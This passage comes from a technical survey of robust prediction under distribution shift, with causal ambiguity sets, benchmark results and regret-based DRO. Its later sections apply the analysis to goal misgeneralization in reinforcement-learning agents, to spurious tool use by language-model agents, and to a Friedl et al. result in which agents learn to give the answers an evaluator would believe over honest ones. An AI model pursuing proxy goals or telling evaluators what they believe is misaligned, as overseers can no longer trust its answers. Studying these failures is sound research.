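At $\gamma'=0$ this is the DRIG solution, $(0.43,0.14,0.43)$, and for $\gamma'\ge 3/4$ it is $(0.75,0.25,0)$. The theorem also gives a general threshold, about 22 here, above which the new directions get no weight, but exceeding it is only a sufficient condition.

Every predictor's double worst case grows linearly with $\gamma'$, at rate $(1+|b_3|)^2$. The rate is 1 for the predictor that drops $X_3$, 1.78 for least squares at the first hospital and 2.04 for DRIG. Extrapolating the shift in $X_2$ without limit raises the rate to 2.25, because $b_3$ then tends to 1/2. Existing methods are therefore close to optimal when new shifts are tiny, but increasingly poor as those shifts grow. A method designed for robustness can do worse than least squares when shifts occur in new directions.

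Kostin and colleagues found this ordering in gene-expression data too. They took 28 always-active genes from a dataset of 622 and predicted each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set combined 10,691 unmodified cells with just 20 cells in which an experiment had suppressed one of the three predictor genes. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from experiments that had suppressed one of the other two predictors. Three training sets and four test mixtures per gene gave 336 combinations, each tested at several shift strengths. Anchor regression and DRIG used $\gamma=50$, and the new predictor used $\gamma=50$ and $C_{\ker}=1$.

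Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when the test data included no new directions, but did worse than least squares as soon as it included any. In those cases, the new predictor did better than all three, by a margin that grew with the share of new directions. Its error also stayed relatively stable as the shifts became stronger. Holding $\gamma$ at 50 probably made the contrast sharper, because strong extrapolation pushes weight onto the unseen directions.

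### How pessimistic the second worst case is

One may object that taking the worst case over models as well as shifts guards against absurdities, such as, in the example, a laboratory reading that causes the disease. For shifts of strength 2 in $X_2$ and 1 in $X_3$, the table compares the actual risk under the example's equations with the worst case over both models and shifts.

| Predictor | Actual risk | Double worst case |
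|---|---|---|
| DRIG (0.43, 0.14, 0.43) | 0.61 | 2.47 |
| Drops $X_3$ (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Best if the graph is known (0.55, 0.18, 0.27) | 0.55 | 2.09 |

The objection is right for someone who knows that $X_3$ is only a reading. Dropping $X_3$ gives a higher actual risk than DRIG, but the graph supports a better predictor than either. Someone without that knowledge cannot rule out the bad models from the data, and cannot see the actual-risk column when choosing.

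The amount of caution also depends on $\gamma'$ and $C$. If $\gamma'=0$, the second worst case disappears, and for small $\gamma'$ the predictor keeps most of its weight on $X_3$. The bound $C$ is harder to justify, because the user has to choose it without help from the data. In the example, the predictor drops $X_3$ once $\gamma'$ reaches $0.75/C$, which is only 0.075 when $C=10$. Choosing a large $C$ to be safe can therefore make the predictor drop a useful feature even when the new shift is very small.

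Better data would reduce the need for such a bound. Kostin and colleagues suggest using the most damaging compatible model to decide which intervention to observe next. In this example, that means adding data from a hospital with a different second machine. With unlimited data, even a slight difference in that machine would be enough to determine the coefficient of $X_3$, and the last term would shrink from $\gamma'(1+|b_3|)^2$ to $\gamma'b_3^2$. The best guaranteed risk for the shifts in the table would then fall from 1.75 to 0.55.

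## Checking the chosen set against real shifts

Choosing an ambiguity set means predicting how future environments will differ from past ones, and data from new environments can prove that prediction wrong. If the set contains every hospital where the predictor will run, then its risk at any of them cannot exceed the worst-case risk computed during fitting. In the running example, the best predictor for machine shifts up to $M=2$ is $(3/4,1/4)$, and its worst-case risk is 0.75. If its risk at a new hospital is 1.25, that hospital lies outside the set. With 100 labeled patients and normal errors, an estimate of that risk has a standard error of about 0.18, so an excess of 0.5 is unlikely to be chance.

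A risk below the bound does not prove that the shift lies inside the set. A shift of strength 0.2 in the disease also lies outside the set, but it gives the same predictor a risk of only 0.74.

### The test procedure

1. Divide the environments, rather than the patients, into three groups: one for fitting, one for choosing settings such as $\gamma$, and one for the final test.
2. Fit ordinary training and every robust method with the same type of model and the same features. Try equally many settings for each, and select among them by the same rule.
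3. In each test environment, find out whether the distribution of the features changed, or the label's dependence on them, or both.
4. Report the average risk and the worst risk over the test environments. Next to them, give the risk of a constant guess and of a model trained in the test environment itself.

Splitting patients at random would put every hospital in both halves, so the test would contain no new hospital. The constant guess serves as a baseline because a predictor can have the same risk everywhere and still be useless. The locally trained model shows how much of the error any method could have avoided.

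The worst of a few test environments is only a rough guide to the worst case. If the hospitals are a random sample from a larger population, there is a 1/11 chance that the next one has a higher risk than all ten test hospitals. This no longer holds if someone picks the test hospitals for being unusual.

For step 3, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits the change in risk into parts. Let $\ell_P(x)$ be a predictor's expected loss at feature value $x$ in the training environment $P$, and $\ell_Q(x)$ the same in the test environment $Q$. Let $S$ be a distribution of features with density proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, which is large only where both environments have data. Then

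$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q-\ell_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q]\big).$$

The middle term compares the two environments at the same feature values, so it measures the change in how the label depends on the features. The outer terms measure the effect of differences in the feature values. One can estimate all three terms by training a classifier to predict which environment a record came from and using its output to reweight the data.

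This split does not show which mechanism changed. As in the last section, normal noise of variance 2 in the machine and extra normal variation of variance 2 in the disease look the same in the features. Each raises the risk of least squares from 0.5 to 1, and the middle term accounts for about 81% of each increase. Telling them apart requires refitting the regression.

| What changed at the test hospital | Risk of least squares | Best coefficients there | Error variance using exposure alone |
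|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) | 1 |
| Machine, strength 2 | 1.00 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1 |
| Disease, strength 2 | 1.00 | (0.25, 0.75) | 3 |
| Variance of exposure, from 1 to 3 | 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) | 1 |

The last column is the direct check on the assumption behind a causal set, that no intervention acts on the disease.

### Generic balls on tabular data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested generic balls on natural shifts. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five tabular datasets covering income, public health insurance, changes of address, taxi rides and traffic accidents. They compared 22 methods, including CVaR balls, chi-square balls and group DRO, and tried 200 settings of each for every pair of training and test environments.

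The table gives the seven shifts they examined most closely. The drop is for boosted trees, a strong standard method for tabular data. The last column is the squared correlation between accuracy in the training environment and in the test environment, across all methods and settings.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from changed dependence of label on features | Squared correlation |
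|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

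Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of environments in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of them, more than half of the drop came from a change in how the label depends on the features. In several popular fairness datasets, however, a model trained on the largest demographic group did almost as well on the smallest group as a model trained on that group, so a robust method has almost nothing to protect against in these datasets.

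The low correlations in the first five rows are a problem for anyone who chooses a radius using data from the training environment. The balls' results varied widely with their settings. They were competitive on three of the seven shifts and did worse on the other four. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues also compared ways of selecting the settings. Selecting for accuracy on the worst subgroup in the training environment worked no better than selecting for average accuracy there, but selecting with a validation set from Puerto Rico improved the balls' results markedly.

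The comparison was slightly uneven because the ball-based methods used neural networks, while many of their competitors used boosted trees. Tree methods did well on six of the seven shifts, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of other methods, so their advantage probably came from fitting the training environment better. A 2025 revision of the study covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. In it, robust methods do no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and the tuning matter more than the ambiguity set or its radius. The original 22 methods included no causally structured set, so those results are evidence against generic balls but not much evidence for or against causally structured sets.

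### Whether causal features transfer better

Causal methods have a weak record on benchmarks too. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz extensively compared methods, including invariant risk minimization and REx, on image datasets and found none that systematically beat ordinary training. Gardner and colleagues later found similar results on tabular data. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) recount both results and test the choice of features instead of the training method.

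They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted each task's features using published research and, for some medical tasks, expert advice. In predicting diabetes, for example, they counted 4 of the 25 features as causal, including education and former smoking. The 17 features they called "arguably causal" included those 4 and others, such as diet and weight, that affect diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. They classed 6 features, including high blood pressure, as effects of the disease. For each set of features, they tuned every method for 50 trials using only data from the training environments. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

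Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the test environments in all 16 tasks, within error bars. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Using all features gave a significantly smaller drop in accuracy between environments in seven tasks. Causal features gave the smaller drop only in hospital mortality, where the model again predicted the most common label. In each of the five tasks with known effects of the target, adding those effects to the causal features raised accuracy in new environments, although a model using only the effects did extremely badly there in two of these tasks. In the eight tasks with enough training environments to use methods such as invariant risk minimization and REx, none of these methods beat standard models that used the arguably causal features.

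To check whether a few misclassified features could explain this, Nastl and Hardt removed or added one feature at a time and drew 500 random subsets per task. The only exception was a task about whether a student answers a question correctly, where accuracy in new environments improved when the model was not given the skill the question tested. That feature is almost certainly a cause.

The study is strong evidence against keeping only the known causes as features in tabular data about people. Keeping only the causes is the right strategy for one ambiguity set, which allows unlimited interventions on the features and none on the target, and only if the data include all the causes. In two of the hospital tasks, Nastl and Hardt labeled 5 of 7,491 features causal. They did not include anchor regression or DRIG, which bound the shifts, in their comparison.

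### Where causally structured sets helped

The best results for such bounded sets come from the single-cell experiments described in the last section. Shen and colleagues found that the worst error and all the quantiles they plotted fell as $\gamma$ rose. DRIG had a lower error than anchor regression in most of the 50 test environments, which suggests that the experiments changed the variances of the genes' activity as well as the means. Group DRO did worse than both. These data suit the theory unusually well, since each training environment comes from a deliberate intervention on one known gene. But the results can't be used to estimate how often DRIG would help in a randomly chosen environment, because of how the researchers selected the test environments.

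Sola and colleagues applied their nonlinear method to the same data. It generally predicted better than an ordinary neural network and invariant risk minimization, especially at larger $\gamma$, and its performance leveled off once $\gamma$ exceeded about 10. They did not compare it with linear DRIG, so it is unclear whether the nonlinear part helped. In their simulations, invariant risk minimization did worse than ordinary training, and they suggest this is because the shifts were finite.

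In intensive care, the gains are smaller or less certain. Shen and colleagues trained models to predict heart rate from 31 features, using 784 patients from four regions of the United States, and tested them on 67 patients from a Boston hospital. DRIG had a lower error than least squares on the pooled data, but anchor regression and group DRO did not. If errors are roughly normal, a mean squared error estimated from 67 patients has a standard error of about 17% of its value, although comparing methods on the same patients is more precise. DRIG's guarantee also does not apply here, because no environment in these data has the weakest noise in every direction. In the much larger study by Londschien and colleagues described earlier, anchor regression helped only slightly.

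Nastl and Hardt point to tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods are useful. One is predicting hospital mortality across a change in the clinical information system, which resembles the new laboratory machine. Another is recognizing animals in the wildlife-camera pictures used by Beery and colleagues.

### Explaining the mixed record

Shifts that are too mild would explain much of this. In the running example, the causal predictor loses to least squares whenever $m<2$, and Nastl and Hardt confirmed in simulations that causal features win only after a strong shift. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024) shows that a benchmark is a fair test of causal methods only if the association between the unstable features and the label reverses, or at least becomes much weaker, at test time. Benchmarks with such a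 reversal do not show a strong positive correlation between accuracy in the training and test environments.

One can therefore plot the two accuracies against each other before drawing conclusions from a benchmark. A strong correlation suggests that being cautious about unstable features cannot improve a model's score on that benchmark. A weak correlation is harder to interpret, because a change in the target's own mechanism could also produce it, and in that case the causal predictor is the wrong choice.

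But mild shifts can't explain why accuracy often fell further with causal features than with all features. In the running example, the causal predictor's risk stays the same when the machine changes. A classifier's accuracy can fall without any change in mechanism if the new environment has more people whose outcomes are hard to predict, but a larger drop in 7 of 16 tasks makes it likely that the relation between the causal features and the target often changed as well.

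Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, found signs of this in Nastl and Hardt's own plots. They looked at the three tasks where causal features did worst relative to all features. Many of the features whose relation to the target changed most were ones that Nastl and Hardt had labeled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task. Many of the remaining features were stable. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or hidden variables affected both the features and the target. If the plots consider one feature at a time, the relation between one cause and the target could also change because another cause, correlated with the first, became more or less common.

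They also ran a simulation in which the causal predictor performs best after a shift. The target is $y=ax+s\,b^\top r+\text{noise}$, and $s$ changes from 1 to −1 at test time. They call $r$ non-causal, but it appears in the equation for the target, so it would ordinarily count as a direct cause whose effect reverses. The simulation therefore shows that relying on stable features helps, whether or not they are the causes.

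Hidden causes can make non-causal features useful even when the shift is large. Take the earlier model with a hidden common cause, $X\leftarrow H+N_X$ and $Y\leftarrow X+2H+N_Y$, and add a feature $W\leftarrow H+N_W$, where $H$ and all the noises have variance 1. $W$ is neither a cause nor an effect of $Y$. If a shift of strength $m$ enters $H$, the risks are as follows.

| Predictor | Risk | At $m=0$ | At $m=4$ |
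|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect of $X$ | $5+4m$ | 5.00 | 21.00 |
| Least squares on $X$ | $3+m$ | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| Least squares on $X$ and $W$ | $7/3+4m/9$ | 2.33 | 4.11 |

$W$ helps because it is a second measurement of $H$. It lowers the risk in training. It also makes the risk grow more slowly with the shift, because it gives the predictor partial information about changes in $H$.

In *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues propose this as the general explanation for Nastl and Hardt's result. They show that adding informative features of this kind makes the target's dependence on the features vary less between environments. The table gives the accuracy they report in new environments for Nastl and Hardt's three kinds of feature set.

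| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| REx with a variance penalty | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Switching from the strict causal set to the arguably causal one accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the remaining features then helps two of the methods and slightly hurts the other three. These results fit the idea that the strict set left out important causes or proxies for them. They give less support to using every available feature regardless of its role.

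In WhyShift, Liu and colleagues fitted one income model for California and one for Puerto Rico, then used a small decision tree to find the people for whom the two models disagreed most. These were largely college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. Because such jobs depend on communication, the researchers suspected that language was the cause and added a census question about English proficiency to the features. With that feature, the accuracy drop between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Changing the radius or $\gamma$ could not have supplied the missing information. The same feature made no significant difference for the move from California to South Dakota.

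Having too few environments, or environments that are too similar, can explain poor results only for methods that learn their set from data. One such method, invariant causal prediction, returned any causes in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its output. But Nastl and Hardt chose their causal features by consulting research, so a lack of environments cannot explain why those features did badly.

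Nastl and Hardt offer another explanation, in which ordinary training is already the right method. If environments differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, the most accurate classifier is the same in all of them, and a flexible model trained on all features comes close to it. This may hold for some of their tasks, but it does not fit most of the large drops in WhyShift, where the way the label depends on the features changed. Handling those drops requires an ambiguity set that contains the actual change, and an f-divergence ball around one state's data does not favor any direction of change.

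### Results that show the set was wrong

The pattern of errors in the test environments usually indicates a particular mistake. For example, the ambiguity set might allow shifts only in the first laboratory machine.

| Result at the test hospitals | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| Risk exceeds the computed worst case, and refitting lowers the weight on the first reading | The bound on the shift is too small |
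| Risk exceeds the computed worst case, and refitting raises the weight on the first reading | The disease changed, or a hidden cause of it did |
| Risk exceeds the computed worst case, and refitting lowers the weight on the second reading | The second machine changed and the set left it out |
| The error variance of the causal predictor differs between hospitals | The mechanism of the disease is not invariant |
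| Ordinary training has a lower risk even at the worst test hospital | The bound is too large, or the set targets the wrong mechanism |

The last row needs care when there are few test hospitals. With a single reading, the predictor for $M=10$ has a higher risk than least squares at every machine shift below about 1.4. If least squares has the lower risk at all the test hospitals, their machines may have differed little from the old one, and a stronger shift could still come. Keeping the larger bound then requires a reason from outside the data, such as knowing that the hospitals are about to buy different machines.

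Refitting needs labeled patients from the new hospital, and Kostin and colleagues work out how many are needed to choose between candidate sets of features. They study linear regression with ample training data, where each candidate gives one predictor. Choosing the best of $K$ candidates takes on the order of $\log K/\Delta$ labeled target patients, where $\Delta$ is the gap in target risk between the best candidate and the others. They prove that no method can reliably do better. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new patients can take on the order of $\log K/\Delta^2$, which is much larger when the gap is small.

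In the running example, the candidates could be exposure alone and exposure with the reading. For $m>2$ the gap between the causal predictor and least squares is $(m-2)/4$, which is 2 at $m=10$ and 0.25 at $m=3$. Detecting that least squares is the wrong choice therefore takes roughly eight times as many patients at $m=3$, the weaker shift, where the mistake also does less harm.

The procedure first fits a local model to half of the new hospital's patients and discards every candidate whose predictions differ from that model's by more than sampling error can explain. The candidates always include the ordinary model that uses all the features. If the procedure discards them all, it returns the local model, and the user knows that neither ordinary training nor any of the proposed invariant sets carries over to this hospital.

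## Applying the analysis to agents that learn the wrong goal

A predictor that relies on an unstable feature gives wrong answers when the feature's relation to the target changes. An agent, which chooses actions instead of making predictions, can also fail by staying skillful but using its skills to reach the wrong outcome.

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing something else. If the agent instead gets stuck or moves at random, they call it a capability failure. Both failures can occur even when the designers' reward is correct.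 In goal misspecification, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as giving a model an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, the reward itself is wrong, as when a reward model favors long answers.

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

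Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's range instead, and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. Such small changes are not always enough. Langosco and colleagues used a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in one corner. When they varied the cheese's position within progressively larger regions around that corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

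The share of coins collected is a poor measure of the agent's goal, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Skill at avoiding hazards could explain the difference.

### The coin's usual position as an unstable feature

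The level generator and the rules of the game serve as the structural causal model. Under those rules, reaching the coin is the only direct cause of reward.

| Earlier term | Laboratory example | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Equations for exposure, disease and reading | Level generator and rules of the game |
| Unstable feature | The reading | The coin's usual position, at the right-hand end |
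| Intervention | A different machine | Placing the coin elsewhere |
| Causal predictor | Uses exposure only | Goes to the coin |
| Risk | Squared error | Reward lost |

Suppose the coin is always at the end of the level in training. A policy that goes to the coin and one that runs to the end then earn the same reward on every training level. An f-divergence ball around the training distribution contains only reweightings of those levels, so the two policies also have the same worst case over the ball.

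Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. They prove that if a training method may return any agent that is optimal in such an environment, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Real training methods produce some optimal agents more readily than others, but this bias may not help. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favor proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent reward.

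### Putting the ball around a hidden cause

If no training level separates the goals, the ambiguity set has to come from the causal model. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) does this for agents whose observations share a hidden cause. In its example, a self-driving car sees heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night, because human activity follows the sun. A policy that relies on this correlation can fail when a special event brings heavy traffic at night.

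Robust reinforcement learning usually puts a ball around the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every current state and action. Ding and colleagues instead put the ball around the distribution of the hidden cause and hold fixed the mechanisms that turn the current state, action and hidden cause into the next state. This gives a factorized ambiguity set for decisions over time. In the driving example, human activity can change a lot while the way it affects traffic stays the same.

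They prove that in some problems with $T$ steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, the best policy for an ordinary ball of any radius has a worst-case total reward at least $T/8$ below that of the best policy for the structured set. This holds if the hidden cause's distribution can shift by more than 1/2 in total variation. The worst case is taken over the structured set, so the best policy for that set must do at least as well, but the theorem shows that its advantage can be large whatever the ball's radius.

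The algorithm has no access to the hidden cause or the graph, so it approximates the set with edited data. It replaces one component of a recorded state with the value from another record that differs strongly in that component but little in the others. A learned causal model then predicts the next state and the reward for the edited state, whereas the edited texts discussed earlier kept their old labels.

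Ding and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated driving and robot tasks. The table averages their results, with the ordinary agent's reward in training conditions set to 1.

| Method | Training conditions | After the correlation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary ball, normal noise added to states | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary ball, uniform noise added to states | 0.95 | 0.32 |
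| Edited states and learned causal model | 0.98 | 0.91 |

As on tabular data, the generic balls gave no protection on average against the shift that occurred, though they helped in a test with small random noise, the kind of change they represent. The experiment measured only reward, so the low scores do not show whether the agents lost their skills or pursued the wrong goal. The editing can also break a true causal link between two components, and Ding and colleagues evaluated it only on low-dimensional states.

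### Why the worst case should use regret

When a designer can generate levels with moved coins, an adversary can search for the ones the agent handles worst. Training on the levels with the lowest reward can select levels where every policy gets a low reward. Suppose reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and a policy that runs to the end always misses a moved coin, so it gets 0 on those levels.

| Level | Goes to the coin: reward | Goes to the coin: regret | Runs to the end: reward | Runs to the end: regret |
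|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The unreachable coin makes the two policies' worst-case rewards equal, just as careless scoring at one hospital made group DRO ignore the new machine at the other. Regret again solves the problem. For a policy $\pi$ with expected reward $V(\pi;\theta)$ on level $\theta$, it is

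$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proposes choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all distributions of levels. This is DRO with regret as the loss and an ambiguity set containing every distribution over the levels the generator can produce.

They first show why ordinary training is not enough. They scale rewards so that no policy can earn more than 1 on a level, and assume training finds a policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the intended goal and the proxy conflict in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training levels, a policy that always pursues the proxy can meet this standard. For example, if the coin is moved in 1% of training levels, a policy that ignores moved coins loses at most 0.01 in average reward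 during training, but it could lose all its reward if every coin is moved after deployment.

A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest worst-case regret, by contrast, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible expected reward under every distribution of levels. Because the policy can observe the whole level, a single policy can act optimally on every level, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and hence on every mixture of levels.

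This also explains why such a large ambiguity set does not make the agent too cautious. In the laboratory example, a single reading does not reveal whether the machine has changed, so protecting the predictor against large shifts raises its risk when none occur. An agent that sees where the coin is can adapt. If it cannot see everything relevant, the guarantee weakens by the smallest worst-case regret that any single policy can achieve.

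The experiments used three games in small mazes. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Ordinary training on randomly generated levels became robust only once the intended goal and the wrong one conflicted in about 10% of the levels in the first and third games, and about 1% in the second. The regret-based methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. In the first game, all of them were robust when the goals conflicted in 1% of the levels.

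The most flexible method, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels. With exact regret values, it remained robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. The trained agents still failed on some levels, however, such as those with particular cheese positions. The methods based on worst-case reward failed even on levels where the goals agreed. Their adversaries quickly filled the store with levels on which the agent earned nothing, so the agent probably had nothing to learn from.

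Exact regret can rarely be computed, because it requires knowing the best possible reward on each level. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's latest reward on a level from the highest reward it has earned there. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse with this estimate than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the levels where the goals conflict, so the agent seldom earns a high reward there by chance, and the estimated regret stays too low. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also found that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels. Its replacement outperformed them, especially when combined with a new way of generating levels.

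### Language-model agents that search on cue

Language models that use tools can learn similar shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python code. In each run they attached an irrelevant cue to one kind of question. They then added the cue to the other kind and counted needless tool calls.

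After training in which the factual questions carried a tag resembling a web index number, the model searched the web in 40.1% of school mathematics problems with the tag and 0.9% of those without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without. A worst-case objective that counts only wrong answers would hardly penalize these searches, even if the ambiguity set included every possible placement of the tag, so the reward also has to change. When Yang and colleagues had another language model judge each tool call and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one, the needless searches almost disappeared.

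They also varied how reliably a cue went with factual questions. The cue here was an instruction to put the final answer between tags. The numbers come from the harder mathematics problems.

| Share of cued training examples that needed search | Increase in needless searches from the cue (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

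Counterexamples in 20% of the cued data were not enough here, but 2% made a large difference in CoinRun, so there is no general rule for how many a designer needs. Each figure comes from a single training run of 30 steps, so the apparent threshold between 70% and 80% is uncertain.

Adding code-related cues to the mathematics problems did not produce a comparable increase in needless Python calls. During training, the model improved at the factual questions but hardly at all at the mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model ties a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on two tasks, but if it is right, an agent could pick up a shortcut as it gets better at its task.

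### An agent's actions change its data

In the worst-case problem, the ambiguity set does not depend on the chosen predictor, but an agent's actions partly determine what it observes. Researchers met this difficulty in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, before they studied goal misgeneralization experimentally. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. This fits the recordings well, but on the road the light comes on only if the policy itself brakes, so the policy never brakes.

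More information can therefore make an imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving study that compared policies with and without access to the car's recent path. The policy with access predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings, but it drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

This fits the earlier framework if we treat every change in what the agent observes as an intervention on its observations. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that predicting the expert's response to all such interventions requires the correct causal graph. Their method trains one network that can switch each feature on or off, then finds the right combination by asking the expert about states where the combinations lead to different actions, or by running the resulting policies and comparing their rewards. Asking the expert this way took far fewer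 questions than a standard method that repeatedly asks what to do in the states the imitator reaches. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recordings to address a common form of the problem, in which the policy copies the previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to direct the policy to the relevant parts of the scene.

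Feedback also complicates reinforcement learning, since every change to the policy changes the data for the next update. In the game with keys and chests, for example, the regret estimates are poor because they depend on rewards the agent has already earned. Language-model agents that store and reuse past interactions also create feedback through their memories. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies how spurious correlations enter through such memories and notes that earlier work did not check whether a retrieved memory has any causal relation to the question.

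### Interventions the designer leaves out

The minimax regret guarantee covers only levels the generator can produce. In their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed only edits that left the cheese where it was, and no regret-based method could prevent goal misgeneralization when the cheese was always in the corner. When they let the edits move the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even without any training levels in which the goals conflicted. The designer had to make the position of the cheese adjustable, but didn't need to know what the wrong goal was. Leaving the position fixed is the same error as leaving a changeable mechanism out of a selection diagram.

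*COvolve* (2026) uses language models to generate both environments and policies, which might produce variations that no designer thought of. But its adversary minimizes the agent's reward and can therefore choose unsolvable levels. The paper mentions regret as a possible remedy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on the levels where the goals conflict. Friedl and colleagues study a case where it is not. An agent answers questions, and an evaluator rewards the answers it believes to be true. If the evaluator is right about every training question but would be wrong about some others, giving honest answers and giving the answers the evaluator would believe both earn full reward in training. Only the questions the evaluator gets wrong can distinguish these two policies. Adding those questions to the training set favors the second policy, because the evaluator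 then rewards answers that match its own mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that if those mistakes are learnable, every agent that is optimal for this reward under all shifts gives the evaluator's answers. Enlarging the ambiguity set cannot fix this without a better evaluator.

### Several goals can produce the same behavior

If an agent has low regret on every level the generator can produce, its goal makes no difference to its performance on those levels. The goal matters on other levels, but good behavior on the generator's levels may not reveal it. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports the second explanation. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall,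 so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions, even though both learned from the same levels.

Randomizing the target's location can also leave the goal ambiguous. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Random placement had ruled out location as a proxy, but color and shape still fit the training data equally well.

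An agent's preferences also depend on what it learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given color and shape in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then gave every agent 276 choices between two objects. A single score per object predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, although training did not require such consistency. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and when the two targets shared a color or shape, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same levels with the same reward and still have different preferences outside those levels.
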